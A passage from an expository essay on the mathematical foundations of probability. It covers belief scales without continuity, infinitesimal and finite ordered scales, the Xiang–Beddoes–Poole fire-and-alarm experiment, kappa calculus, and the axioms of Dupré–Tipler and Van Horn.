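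To see this, take all quotients x/y of values on the scale, with y not 0, together with their negatives. Products and quotients of these numbers have the same form. To add x/y and z/w, we need the numerator xw + zy, which may exceed 1. Halving the numerator and denominator fixes this, since 1/2 is on the scale. Subtraction works because p − q = p(1 − q/p) when q is less than p. So these numbers form a field. Any of them between 0 and 1 is a quotient of a smaller value by a larger one, so it was already on the scale.

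Conversely, every subfield gives a scale that satisfies the axioms. The family consists of belief functions that assign probabilities from the subfield. When the evidence has probability 0, a function uses another set of weights from the same subfield, so every conditional belief has a value. Axiom 10 requires the family to contain a function with given beliefs a, b and c along a chain. The probabilities needed for this function are products of a, b, c and their complements, so they are also in the subfield.

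Different subfields give different scales, even after relabelling. A relabelling that preserves the order, multiplication and 1 − x also preserves sums and quotients, so it leaves every fraction unchanged. It also leaves every other value unchanged, because the fractions on either side of that value are unchanged.

The closest published result comes from fuzzy logic, which deals with degrees of truth instead of degrees of belief. In *The LΠ and LΠ½ logics*, Esteva, Godo and Montagna (2001) studied a logic that combines two fuzzy logics, one with 1 − x and a sum cut off at 1, and the other with multiplication and division. They showed that every totally ordered algebra for this logic is the part between 0 and 1 of either an ordered field or the whole numbers. The whole numbers give {0, 1}, and under the Archimedean condition the ordered field is a subfield of the real numbers. Esteva and Godo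 (1999), in *Putting together Lukasiewicz and product logics*, had embedded these algebras only in ordered rings, where division need not be possible. The combined logic has the same scales as Aleliunas's theory, although he had used his theorem to argue against fuzzy logic.

### Countable scales

The smallest scale beyond true and false consists of the fractions from 0 to 1. It is countable, meaning you can list its values in a sequence, for example by denominator. A computer can store each value exactly as a pair of whole numbers.

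This scale has no value whose square is 1/2. Two steps can together be exactly as credible as heads on a fair coin, as when their beliefs are 2/3 and 3/4, but not if the two steps are equally credible. A larger scale fills that hole. It contains the numbers a + b√2 from 0 to 1, where a and b are fractions. Division stays within this form because

1/(a + b√2) = (a − b√2)/(a² − 2b²).

The scale contains √2 − 1, about 0.414, and its complement 2 − √2, about 0.586. Dividing the first by the second gives √2/2, about 0.707. This is the square root of 1/2, but it has no square root on this scale.

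A countable scale can contain every root of its values. The numbers from 0 to 1 that solve polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients form a countable scale, and every value on it has a square root, a cube root and so on. Aczél used continuity to obtain these roots, but this scale has them even though it lacks 1/π, and uncountably many real numbers are missing between any two of its values.

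Holes cause trouble only when claims are infinite. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The probability that this happens on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, which is a fraction. The probability that it happens on a toss whose number is a perfect square is

1/2 + 1/16 + 1/512 + 1/65,536 + …,

or about 0.5645. In binary notation this number has a 1 in the first, fourth, ninth and sixteenth places and so on. The digits never repeat, so the number is not a fraction. Any other number from 0 to 1 also has binary digits, and these pick out a set of tosses with that probability. So one coin is enough to require the whole interval, if belief in an infinite list of alternatives must be the sum of the separate beliefs. Aleliunas avoided this by allowing only finite sentences as claims.

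### Infinitely small doubts

So far every scale has been Archimedean. Without that condition, cancellation no longer follows from the axioms, so we have to assume it. Then the argument about fields still works, because it used only the order and the operations. The scale is the part of an ordered field between 0 and 1, but the field may contain infinitely small numbers.

Let ε be such a number, greater than 0 but smaller than every positive fraction. A claim with belief 1 − ε is not quite certain, but chaining steps that each have belief 1 − ε never brings belief down to 1/2, as in the earlier counterexample about cancellation.

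The auditor whose slight doubts never add up to a grave one can use such a scale. Give a belief with n grave doubts and an amount r of slight doubt the label

2⁻ⁿ(1 − ε)ʳ,

where (1 − ε)ʳ stands for the series 1 − rε + r(r − 1)ε²/2 − …. Multiplying two labels adds the n's and the r's, as required. A larger n always lowers the label by more than any r can, and for equal n a larger r lowers it. The labels therefore keep the order and turn F into multiplication, which no real labels could do.

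Arnborg and Sjödin proved a general theorem about such scales. Besides total order and the usual behaviour of impossible and certain claims, they assume the following:

- F and S are defined for all values, and G for any x and y with x at most S(y). They call this closedness, since it means that the results of these operations are always degrees of belief on the scale.
- F and G are symmetric and associative, and F distributes over G, as in (x + y)z = xz + yz.
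- F and G are strictly increasing, except that F(x, 0) = 0, and S is strictly decreasing.

Every scale of this kind embeds in exactly one smallest ordered field, where F is multiplication and G is addition. Squaring the labels would preserve products but not sums, so there is no free exponent. Aleliunas's axioms, together with total order and cancellation, imply all these conditions, because axiom 10 supplies a belief function for each case to be compared.

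Arnborg and Sjödin do not require division, so they admit scales that axiom 12 excludes. For example, the finite decimals satisfy their conditions. The smallest field that contains the finite decimals is the field of all fractions, but they leave out fractions such as 1/3. A scale with division contains every element between 0 and 1 of the smallest field that contains it.

They conclude that, under these assumptions and refinability, the most general rational way to describe uncertainty is an extended probability distribution, which may include infinitely small values. If some degrees of belief are incomparable, they propose a set of such distributions, with one claim more credible than another only if every distribution ranks it higher. The probabilities take values in an ordered field, which can be very large. John Conway's "surreal" numbers, for example, form an ordered field that contains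 a copy of every other ordered field.

They admit that this generality may not be needed in practice, and they warn that a method which lets people use sets of extended distributions will encourage them to define things they cannot possibly understand.

They think the Archimedean condition, separability and the assumption that beliefs are real numbers are only different ways of ruling out infinitesimal probabilities. They find none of these assumptions compelling, except perhaps real-valued beliefs for someone who strictly maximises expected utility. They are right that the assumptions all rule out infinitesimals when the scale has addition. For example, Terrence Fine's version of the Archimedean condition concerns repeated sums and Aleliunas's concerns repeated products, but in an ordered field both hold exactly when there are no infinitesimals.

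The condition expresses a judgement that enough slight doubts can outweigh a serious one. The example of the bank statement with a thousand entries supports that judgement for ordinary doubts, so the condition need not be arbitrary.

Belief scales with infinitesimals also stay close to ordinary probability. Every value from 0 to 1 in an ordered field is infinitely close to exactly one real number. Replacing each belief with that number preserves the product and negation rules, but it gives 1 − ε the same value as certainty. The auditor's labels become 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the slight doubts disappear. Because the replacement loses this information, it is not a rescaling in Cox's sense.

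### Where infinitesimals help

The case for infinitesimals is stronger when there are infinitely many possibilities. In a lottery that draws one positive whole number, with every number equally credible, any n numbers together have belief at most 1, so each has belief at most 1/n, for every n. On an Archimedean scale, the belief that the lottery draws 7 must therefore be 0, the same as for an impossible claim. The product rule then doesn't determine the belief in 7 given "7 or 8", because 0 times anything is 0. If each number instead has an infinitesimal belief ε, the conditional belief is ε/(2ε) = 1/2. A reasoner without infinitesimals can still adopt 1/2, but only as a separate judgement.

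People spoke of infinitely small probabilities long before anyone defined them formally. Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, gives the example of Blaise Pascal, who excluded them from his wager argument. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti discovered that rankings of events by probability are in general non-Archimedean. This means that the Archimedean condition is a real restriction on rankings, which are also the starting point of Aleliunas's approach. De Finetti considered infinitesimal probabilities a few years later but kept to real numbers. Mathematicians long suspected that infinitesimals were inconsistent, until Abraham Robinson gave them a rigorous basis in the 1960s.

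An ordered field defines only finite sums, so it does not determine how the beliefs in all the lottery's numbers add up to 1. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2013) replaces the usual rule for infinite sums. In its theory, every set of outcomes has a probability, and only the impossible event has probability 0. *Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) uses hyperrational numbers, an extension of the fractions, so that infinitely many infinitesimal probabilities can add up to 1.

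### When the order of the steps matters

Aleliunas pointed out that his theorem does not need axiom 11, which helps to make F symmetric. This is true only because the scale is Archimedean. A division ring is like a field, except that xy may differ from yx. Every Archimedean ordered division ring is a subfield of the real numbers, a result that *Associativity and Commutativity of Partially Ordered Rings* (2023) describes as long known. Some non-Archimedean ordered division rings are not commutative, and Cho used them to construct scales.

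For a concrete case, let t be infinitely large, let x be so small that even tx is infinitely small, and require that xt = 2tx. Then

(1 − tx)(1 − x) = 1 − (t + 1)x + tx²

(1 − x)(1 − tx) = 1 − (t + 1)x + 2tx².

Belief in a conjunction now depends on which of the two doubtful steps comes first, though the difference is infinitely small. Such a scale satisfies all of Aleliunas's axioms except axiom 11. So anyone who gives up the Archimedean condition needs that axiom, or another argument for symmetry, to get an ordered field.

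### What continuity contributed

In Aczél's proof, continuity supplied the Archimedean condition, because it ruled out any limit above 0 for a falling chain of equally doubtful steps.

That argument needs a continuous F and an interval without gaps, in which every decreasing sequence has a limit. Multiplication is continuous in every ordered field, including those with infinitesimals. But if ε is a positive infinitesimal, the powers of 1 − ε keep decreasing without approaching a limit, so the argument cannot use continuity.

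On the auditor's original scale, which contains all real numbers above 0 and up to 1, chains of slight doubts approached 0.5, and F jumped there. With the new labels, the chains stay above field elements such as 3/4, so they no longer approach 1/2, and multiplication has no jump. The auditor's ranking of beliefs is the same in both cases.

Excluding gaps is enough to remove infinitesimals. If ε is a positive infinitesimal, the increasing sequence ε, 2ε, 3ε and so on has no least upper bound. If it had one, L, then every term nε = (n + 1)ε − ε would be at most L − ε, so L − ε would be a smaller upper bound.

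According to *A characterisation of ordered abstract probabilities* (2019), this kind of completeness can force a scale to be the full interval from 0 to 1. This holds for any scale with more than two values that has a partial addition, a negation and a product that distributes over sums, if every increasing sequence has a least upper bound and a product is 0 only when one of its factors is. The result does not assume total order, division or real numbers.

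Continuity on an interval excludes both infinitesimals and holes. Aleliunas's Archimedean condition excludes infinitesimals but allows holes, so a scale of fractions is acceptable.

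## Belief scales with finitely many values

Every scale in the previous section was infinite except {0, 1}. People who grade their beliefs as "likely" or "unlikely" use only a few values. Aleliunas's axioms allow such scales, but a totally ordered one with three or more values cannot embed in the real numbers.

To see why, let p be the lowest value above 0. By axiom 8, two possible steps never combine into an impossible one, so p · p is not 0. It is also no higher than p, and no value lies between 0 and p, so p · p = p. Like the crude reasoner's 1/2, p is idempotent, so it has no numerical label and the scale is not Archimedean.

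### An expert's vocabulary

In *Can Uncertainty Management Be Realized in a Finite Totally Ordered Probability Algebra?*, Xiang, Beddoes and Poole (1989) asked whether finite scales are useful anyway. They were building an expert system to interpret EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The specialists they consulted said they described uncertainty with a few terms such as "likely" and "possibly", not with numbers. A program that reasoned in those terms could take in the specialists' knowledge directly and explain its conclusions in their language. The scale had to be totally ordered so that the system could rank competing diagnoses.

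Xiang and colleagues restricted an unpublished theorem by Aleliunas to finite scales and arrived at ten conditions. As before, pq means F(p, q).

1. The product of two values is always on the scale, and raising a factor never lowers it.
2. pq = qp.
3. p(qr) = (pq)r.
4. pq is no higher than p or q.
5. pq is 0 only if p or q is 0.
6. If p is at most q, some value r satisfies p = rq.
7. 0 is the lowest value and 1 the highest.
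8. p · 1 = p.
9. The negation function S is defined for every value and strictly reverses the order.
10. S(S(p)) = p.

The n values, in descending order, are e₁ (certain) to eₙ (impossible). Negation, S, reverses this order, and the only way to do that is to exchange the highest value with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. So S(eₖ) = eₙ₊₁₋ₖ. If n is even, no value is its own negation, so the scale has no value for the chance of heads on a fair coin.

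### How the idempotent values fix the product table

Condition 6, division, is the main constraint on the product. It implies that an idempotent value p satisfies pq = min(p, q) for every q, by the argument that used continuity for Aczél's theorem. It also implies that multiplying eⱼ by each value on the scale produces every value from eⱼ down to 0. So when one factor moves down the scale by one place, the product moves down by at most one place, since otherwise it would skip a value.

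Between two neighbouring idempotents, the product therefore adds the number of places each factor lies below the upper idempotent, and stops at the lower one. For example, a scale with eight values can have idempotents e₁, e₄, e₇ and e₈. Then e₂e₂ = e₃ and e₂e₃ = e₄, but e₃e₃ is also e₄, because products of values above e₄ cannot fall below it. Below e₄, places are counted from e₄, so e₅e₅ = e₆ and e₅e₆ = e₇. If an idempotent separates the two factors, the product is the lower factor, so e₂e₅ = e₅.

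The idempotent values thus determine the whole table. The values e₁, eₙ and, by the argument about the lowest possible value, eₙ₋₁ are always idempotent. Each of the other n − 3 values can be idempotent or not, and every choice gives a table that meets the ten conditions. This gives 2ⁿ⁻³ scales with n values, so there is one scale for n = 3, two for n = 4 and 32 for n = 8.

Gaspar Mayor and Joan Torrens found the same structure in fuzzy logic in the early 1990s, as Esteva, García-Cerdaña and Godo recount in *Smooth Finite T-norms and Their Equational Axiomatization*. Their count is twice as large for a scale of the same size because they let two possible values combine into an impossible one, so the value just above the bottom, combined with itself, can give either itself or the bottom value. They also proved that division is possible exactly when the product never skips a place on the scale.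 Godo and Carles Sierra had already required this of scales made of words, because they too wanted to avoid assigning arbitrary numbers to the words.

### Two tables for four words

For the scale {certain, likely, unlikely, impossible}, "likely" may or may not be idempotent. If it is, the product is always the lower of the two values:

| min table | certain | likely | unlikely | impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
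| **certain** | certain | likely | unlikely | impossible |
| **likely** | likely | likely | unlikely | impossible |
| **unlikely** | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely | impossible |
| **impossible** | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

If it is not, two likely steps make an unlikely conjunction, and nothing else changes:

| stepwise table | certain | likely | unlikely | impossible |
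|---|---|---|---|---|
| **certain** | certain | likely | unlikely | impossible |
| **likely** | likely | unlikely | unlikely | impossible |
| **unlikely** | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely | impossible |
| **impossible** | impossible | impossible | impossible | impossible |

Xiang and colleagues stated, without proof, that a finite scale satisfies Aleliunas's axioms exactly when it meets the ten conditions. The stepwise table is a counterexample. Suppose snow tomorrow is unlikely and a late bus is likely if it snows. Axiom 10 requires some member of the family to assign these values.

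Snow with a late bus is then unlikely, so "not both" is likely. "No snow" is also likely, and it implies "not both". By the product rule, multiplying the belief in "no snow" given "not both" by "likely" must give "likely". In the stepwise table, only "certain" does that. Snow is therefore impossible given "not both", which makes snow with a punctual bus impossible. But snow is unlikely, and a punctual bus is unlikely if it snows. Unlikely times unlikely is unlikely, so the product rule also makes snow with a punctual bus unlikely, contradicting the first result.

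The same contradiction arises on every scale of four or more values in which e₂ is not idempotent, with e₂ in place of "likely" and eₙ₋₁ in place of "unlikely". This excludes at least half of the 2ⁿ⁻³ scales with n values. For n = 8, it excludes 16 of the 32.

The min table passes this check, because in it "likely" times "likely" is "likely". To construct beliefs that fit the table, we can rank the possible outcomes by plausibility, without ties. Given any evidence, a claim is certain if it is true in every remaining outcome and impossible if it is true in none. Otherwise, it is likely if it is true in the highest-ranked remaining outcome and unlikely if it is not. Someone who reasons this way can never consider two outcomes equally plausible, even heads and tails.

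### Two defects in division

A diagnostic system works backwards from symptoms to causes, which requires division. By Bayes' theorem, belief in a disease given a symptom is belief in "disease and symptom" divided by belief in the symptom. For the four words, the quotients that cause trouble are these:

| Belief in the symptom | Belief in disease and symptom | Disease given symptom, min table | Disease given symptom, stepwise table |
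|---|---|---|---|
| likely | likely | likely or certain | certain |
| likely | unlikely | unlikely | unlikely or likely |
| unlikely | unlikely | unlikely, likely or certain | unlikely, likely or certain |

Xiang and colleagues named two defects. **Ambiguity-generation** means that a division returns a range of values instead of one. **Denominator-indifference** means that the quotient equals the numerator even when the denominator is below certainty. In the min table, the disease is unlikely given the symptom whether the symptom is likely or certain. With real-number probabilities, halving the probability of the symptom while keeping that of "disease and symptom" fixed doubles the probability of the disease given the symptom.

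To measure ambiguity, they counted the surplus values in all the ranges of a division table, so that a range of three values contributes two. The total is

(n − 1)(n − 2)/2

for every scale with n values, whatever its product table. The reason is a matter of counting. Multiplying eⱼ by each of the n values can produce only the n + 1 − j values from eⱼ down, so j − 1 factors are surplus. Adding these up for every denominator except 0 gives the formula. Both four-word tables have a total of 3, and every eight-value scale has 21.

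Dividing the total by the number of possible divisions gives the relative ambiguity,

(n − 2)/(n + 2),

which is 1/3 for four values and 0.6 for eight. It approaches 1 as the scale grows, and Xiang and colleagues concluded that adding more words does not help. The measure is an average, though, and an average surplus of less than one value would hardly matter on a scale of a hundred. The trouble is that the surplus is concentrated in a few divisions. In the min table for a hundred values, dividing e₉₉ by itself can give anything except impossible.

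Denominator-indifference has its own count, the number of pairs of a numerator and a lower-than-certain denominator for which the quotient is just the numerator. Against it they set a table's mobility, the number of pairs of values whose product is lower than both. For every scale with n values,

indifference + mobility = (n − 2)(n − 3)/2.

With eight values the sum is 15. The min table has indifference 15 and mobility 0, while the fully stepwise table, whose only idempotents are e₁, e₇ and e₈, has indifference 0 and mobility 15. High mobility drives products quickly down to eₙ₋₁, and dividing eₙ₋₁ by any value between certain and impossible is ambiguous on the stepwise table. A table with less indifference therefore has these problems more often, and vice versa.

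The order of operations also matters when division gives a range of values. On the min table with eight values, e₂e₅ divided by e₅ can be anything from e₅ to e₁, but dividing e₅ by e₅ first and then multiplying by e₂ gives only the range from e₅ to e₂.

### Fire, smoke and a tampered alarm

Xiang and colleagues then programmed all 32 scales with eight values and gave each the same small problem. A fire can cause smoke and set off an alarm, and tampering can also set off the alarm. They took the problem from earlier work by Poole and Eric Neufeld, which used ordinary probabilities, and replaced each number with a value on the scale:

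| Belief | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| fire | 0.01 | e₆ |
| tampering | 0.02 | e₆ |
| smoke, if there is a fire | 0.9 | e₂ |
| smoke, if there is no fire | 0.01 | e₆ |
| alarm, if there is a fire and tampering | 0.5 | e₄ |
| alarm, if there is only a fire | 0.99 | e₂ |
| alarm, if there is only tampering | 0.85 | e₂ |
| alarm, if there is neither | 0.0001 | e₇ |

With real numbers, the probability of fire is 0.48 given smoke, 0.37 given the alarm and 0.98 given both. Either sign alone has another plausible explanation, but only a fire readily explains both. A useful scale should at least rank fire as more likely given both signs than given either one alone.

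None of the 32 scales did so clearly:

- On 8 scales, belief in fire was e₆ given smoke, e₆ given the alarm and e₆ given both.
- On 16 scales, all three beliefs were the same range of values.
- On the remaining 8, belief in fire given both signs was a range covering at least half of the scale.

On the scale with idempotents e₁, e₅, e₇ and e₈, if "fire" has belief e₆, then "no fire" has belief S(e₆) = e₃. "Fire and smoke" has belief e₂e₆ = e₆, and "smoke without fire" has belief e₆e₃ = e₆, because e₅ separates the factors in both products.

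The scale has no addition, so one must find belief in smoke by negating the belief that neither case holds. Belief that "smoke without fire" is false is S(e₆) = e₃. Given that, belief in "fire and smoke" is e₆/e₃ = e₆, and belief that it is false is e₃ again. Neither case holds with belief e₃e₃ = e₅, so belief in smoke is S(e₅) = e₄. Two cases that each have a probability of about 0.01 have thus added up to the value that stands for 0.5 in the table of inputs. Belief in fire given smoke is then

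e₆/e₄ = e₆,

since e₆ is the only value whose product with e₄ is e₆.

A longer calculation of the same kind gives belief e₆ in fire given the alarm, and belief e₄ in smoke given the alarm. Given both smoke and the alarm, the belief in fire is e₂e₆/e₄ = e₆. It was also e₆ before anyone saw smoke or heard the alarm, so the evidence has not changed it.

On the scale with idempotents e₁, e₄, e₇ and e₈, the same final step is e₂e₅/e₅ = e₅/e₅, which can be anything from e₄ to certain. Since e₂ is not idempotent on either scale, Aleliunas's axioms exclude both. That objection does not apply to the min table, but its results are no better, since belief in fire given smoke, given the alarm and given both can each be anything from e₆ to e₁.

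The scales did somewhat better at reasoning from causes to effects, which takes fewer operations. Some correctly made smoke less credible than the alarm, given tampering. Computing belief in fire given both signs takes 19 products, 9 divisions and 14 negations, and the authors saw no way to choose inputs that kept every intermediate value out of the bad regions of the division table.

They conjectured that no finite scale can support a useful system for reasoning under uncertainty. They blamed finiteness because they regarded the axioms as necessary for any such reasoning and a total order as probably necessary. Their evidence came from one network with four variables, and the other inputs they tried, though not systematically, gave much the same results. Their choice of inputs also added to the difficulty. "No fire" has probability 0.99, but the forced negation gives it the value e₃, which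 is lower than e₂, the value that stands for probabilities from 0.85 to 0.99.

### Why strict increase rules out finite scales

Later results explain the failures without relying on an example. Weydert (1994), in *General Belief Measures*, required that conditioning on an independent, possible event never change which of two claims is more credible, which amounts to strict increase. He proved that if the scale also has division, the values above impossible form one half of an ordered group, the structure in Hölder's theorem. That half is infinite unless the scale is {0, 1}, so none of the 32 scales, which all have division, can have strict increase.

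A finite scale with addition is similarly limited. *A characterisation of ordered abstract probabilities* proves that any scale meeting its completeness condition splits into a part where values can be halved endlessly and a part that is a Boolean algebra, the algebra of true-or-false statements. Every finite scale meets the condition, but its nonzero values cannot be halved endlessly, so it must be a Boolean algebra. The only totally ordered Boolean algebra with more than one value is {0, 1}.

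### Scales without a negation function

Another response, taken by possibility theory, is to keep a coarse scale and give up axiom 7, under which belief in a claim determines belief in its negation. Dubois, Fariñas del Cerro and colleagues (1994), in *An ordinal view of independence with application to plausible reasoning*, noted that any totally ordered set can replace the numbers from 0 to 1 in that theory, so an ordered list of words is enough. Division is ambiguous when several values r satisfy min(r, q) = p, so they take the highest, on the principle of ruling out as little as possible. *Possibilistic Computation Tree Logic over Finitely-Valued Kripke Structures* (2025) uses finite scales to check properties of systems with uncertain behaviour.

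The convention replaces each range with one value, but evidence still doesn't accumulate. Suppose fire, tampering and smoke without fire each have possibility e₆, and everything that the inputs make probable has possibility 1. After smoke and the alarm, fire has possibility e₆. The rival explanation, tampering plus smoke from another source, has possibility min(e₆, e₆) = e₆. The two explanations tie, as fire and its rival did after smoke alone, because min makes two unlikely coincidences no less possible than one.

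Darwiche and Ginsberg (1992), in *A Symbolic Generalization of Probability Theory*, also dropped the negation function but put fewer restrictions on the product. They kept a partial sum, required a way to condition on new evidence, and derived a product from these. Of the six systems they described, only probability and its mirror image, improbability, had a negation function. They proved that their framework preserves four patterns of plausible reasoning described by Pólya, including the pattern that confirming a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible. The finite scales in the fire example violated that pattern or left it undecided.

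One of their systems is the kappa calculus, which grew out of work by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. It uses whole numbers that can be read as degrees of surprise, where zero means unsurprising, and it adds infinity for the impossible. The surprise of "V and V'" is the surprise of V plus the surprise of V' given V, and the surprise of "V or V'" is the smaller of their two surprises. A claim and its negation cannot both be surprising, but if a claim has surprise 0, its negation can have any surprise, so no function S can determine the surprise of a negation from the surprise of the claim.

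Each degree of surprise represents roughly a factor of ten in probability. If probabilities from 0.1 upwards count as surprise 0 and those from 0.01 up to 0.1 count as surprise 1, then fire, tampering and smoke without fire each have surprise 1. An alarm with neither cause has surprise 3, and the other inputs have surprise 0. After smoke alone, "fire" and "no fire" both have surprise 1, and the same is true after the alarm alone. After both signs, fire still has surprise 1, while the best rival explanation, tampering and stray smoke, has 1 + 1 = 2, so fire is now correctly favoured.

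The whole numbers are an infinite scale, but this calculation never goes above 4. In Darwiche and Ginsberg's framework the product need not exist for every pair of values, so one can keep only the degrees 0 to 6 and infinity. This scale has eight values, the same number as each of the 32 scales that failed, and it gives the right ranking. The conjecture was therefore too broad, since it assumed axiom 7 and a product for every pair. A short scale still supports only short chains of reasoning. On this one, seven successive steps of surprise 1 have no value, because the finite degrees stop at 6.

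Giang and Sandilya (2004) later developed a decision theory for such scales in *Decision Making for Symbolic Probability*. They represented preferences by utilities defined on pairs of values, because one value no longer determines the other.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994), Henrion, Provan and colleagues tested the kappa calculus on a larger diagnostic problem, a car that won't start. Their network had nine specific faults, three catch-all causes and ten possible findings, such as the state of the lights and the fuel gauge. They ran 116 test cases with ordinary probabilities and with degrees of surprise, and recorded the probability each method assigned to the true fault. For the surprise method, they divided the probability equally among the least surprising faults.

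The two methods performed almost identically when faults were rare. Both gave the true fault an average probability of about 0.15 with one finding and about 0.47 with all ten. When the authors raised the prior probabilities of the faults, the results stayed close up to an average prior of about 0.03. The surprise method did much worse at 0.09 and 0.21, as one would expect of a scale that cannot distinguish 0.1 from 0.9. The authors stressed that they had tested a single, simple network. They also derived the degrees of surprise from existing probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether a mechanic could supply them directly.

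### Coarse words with exact arithmetic

The EEG specialists objected to stating numbers, but a program can respect that objection and still compute with numbers. One could assign a single number to each value in the table of inputs, with 0.9 for e₂, 0.5 for e₄, 0.01 for e₆ and 0.0001 for e₇, and then use ordinary probability.

| Evidence | Fire, original probabilities | Fire, one number per word |
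|---|---|---|
| smoke | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| alarm | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| both | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Four words give enough information for this problem, but the finite scales failed because they rounded every intermediate result to one of their own values.

Experiments on larger networks gave similar results. *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure*, by Oniśko and Druzdzel, cited several studies in which the overall precision of a network's probabilities was not crucial. *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024) randomly distorted the probabilities in several medical networks and counted correct diagnoses. The largest network had 70 variables for liver disease and was tested on 699 patient records. Small distortions hardly changed the number of correct diagnoses, but larger ones reduced it. Probabilities that were too extreme, as those of overconfident experts tend to be,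 did much less harm than probabilities that were too cautious, which suggests that the number assigned to a phrase like "almost certain" should not be too cautious.

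## Proofs that replace continuity with other assumptions

A proposition is a string of finitely many symbols, so the propositions of any language can be listed. Dupré and Tipler argued that a theorem about propositions should therefore not begin with properties of the continuum. Several proofs since 2000 try to avoid assuming that F is continuous, and each assumes something else instead. The reasoners described earlier, such as the crude one and Halpern's, help show how much these new assumptions exclude.

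### Plausible values for unknown quantities

Dupré and Tipler extended the theory from propositions to numbers. They call a quantity an "unknown" if it has a definite value that we may not know, such as Beethoven's weight in pounds on his fifth birthday. Its plausible value PV(X|C) is the value one would give X on the information C. Someone who knows roughly what five-year-olds weigh might say 45.

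A proposition A enters the theory through its indicator I_A, an unknown that equals 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Belief in A given C is then defined as PV(I_A|C). Of their nine axioms, Dupré and Tipler thought the most economical choice was these three:

- **Order.** If C implies that X is at most Y, then PV(X|C) is at most PV(Y|C).
- **Change of units.** PV(aX + b|C) = a · PV(X|C) + b for all numbers a and b. Someone whose plausible value for the temperature outside is 20 degrees Celsius must also say 68 degrees Fahrenheit.
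- **Conditioning.** For fixed A and C, PV(X · I_A|C) depends only on PV(X|A and C).

The proof takes a few lines. Let p be PV(X|A and C). The known number p also has plausible value p, so given A and C, X and p have the same plausible value. By the conditioning axiom, X · I_A and p · I_A then have the same plausible value given C, and the change of units takes p outside:

PV(X · I_A|C) = PV(p · I_A|C) = p · PV(I_A|C).

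If X is the indicator of B, this is the product rule. For the die, let A be "above two" and B be "even". Given A, the indicator of B has plausible value 1/2. A prize of 1 for "above two and even" is therefore worth as much as a prize of 1/2 for "above two", which is worth 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3. The negation rule follows from setting a = −1 and b = 1, because the indicator of "not A" is 1 − I_A.

The proof uses neither associativity nor density, but its axioms already contain much of the result. The negation rule is a special case of the change of units. For the product rule, the change of units becomes F(rx, y) = rF(x, y) in Cox's notation. Since F(1, y) = y, setting x = 1 gives F(r, y) = ry.

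Halpern's reasoner violates this axiom. Given that the outcome is 10 or 11, the reasoner's belief in outcome 10 is 3/5, so a prize of 1 for outcome 10 should be worth as much as a prize of 3/5 for "10 or 11". The second prize is worth 3/5 · 5/19 = 3/19, but the reasoner values the first at (3 − δ)/19. Dupré and Tipler concluded that the counterexample fails wherever plausibility has a meaning that does not depend on the choice of scale. The example does break their axiom, but the axiom multiplies by the belief 3/5, and the example had raised the question of whether beliefs multiply.

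The change of units also fixes the scale, which Cox left to convention. Suppose someone values an unknown that is never negative by averaging its square roots and squaring the result. For a fair coin, the indicator of heads then has plausible value (1/2)² = 1/4, and a prize of 2 for heads has plausible value (√2/2)² = 1/2, twice as much. This reasoner respects order, rescales correctly and satisfies the conditioning axiom, and so obeys the product rule. But the indicator of tails also gets 1/4, when it should get 3/4 because it equals 1 minus the indicator of heads. The number b in the axiom, which moves the zero point, excludes this reasoner. Cox would have said that the reasoner merely uses squared probabilities as labels, but Dupré and Tipler count this reasoner as irrational, along with one who uses the kinked scale.

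The conditioning axiom is also a stronger assumption than it appears. The median is a reasonable best guess and respects both order and changes of units, but someone who guesses by medians will reject the axiom. Suppose a raffle has five equally credible tickets, and let A be "ticket 3, 4 or 5 wins". Let X always be 1, and let Y be 0 if ticket 3 wins and 1 otherwise. Given A, both have median 1. Without that information, X · I_A is 1 for three of the five tickets and has median 1, but Y · I_A is 1 for only two and has median 0. The axiom is compelling if plausible values are meant as fair prices, but the argument then comes close to the old one from betting.

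Dupré and Tipler summarised their method as "existence implies a strong form of uniqueness". If the plausible value of X + Y depends only on the plausible values of X and Y, it has to be their sum, because the rule must also hold when X and Y are known numbers, and known numbers add. They pointed out that the same reasoning would give a false result for products. Any rule for PV(XY) would have to be multiplication, but if X is the indicator of heads for a fair coin, then X times X is still X, with plausible value 1/2 and not 1/4. So the assumption that a rule exists can be false, and it makes up most of the content of these axioms.

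These premises are different from the assumption of a continuous, strictly increasing F, but not weaker. They don't require smoothness or density, but they do require a value for every real multiple of every indicator, and they fix the scale in advance. Dupré and Tipler published a revised version in 2009 as *New axioms for rigorous Bayesian probability*.

### Probability as a ratio of counted cases

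The theorem in Van Horn's *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) starts from classical propositional logic, in which a premise either implies a conclusion or doesn't, and requires four features of that logic to still hold when degrees of belief are added. It does not assume that these degrees are numbers, that any two are comparable, or that F and S exist. A|X denotes the belief in A when the sentence X is all the information one has.

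- **R1.** Replacing X by an equivalent sentence, or A by one that is equivalent given X, changes nothing.
- **R2.** Introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation changes no belief about sentences that do not contain it.
- **R3.** Adding information that shares no symbols with A or X changes nothing.
- **R4.** If X implies that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then A|X is strictly lower than B|X.

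A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose the premise is "a or b" and we want the belief in a. Three cases are possible: a alone, both, and b alone. R2 lets us introduce a symbol for each, say t₁, t₂ and t₃. R1 then lets us rewrite the premise as "exactly one of t₁, t₂ and t₃ is true", together with the definitions of a as "t₁ or t₂" and of b as "t₂ or t₃". The question is now about "t₁ or t₂". The symbols a and b occur only in their own definitions, so R2 lets us delete them. We are left with the belief that one of the first two of three cases holds, and every question with two favourable cases out of three reduces to the same form.

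R3 connects questions with different numbers of cases. If two of three cases are favourable, adding the irrelevant information that exactly one of u₁ and u₂ is true gives six cases, four of them favourable, without changing the belief. Two out of three is therefore the same degree of belief as four out of six, and in general only the fraction of favourable cases matters.

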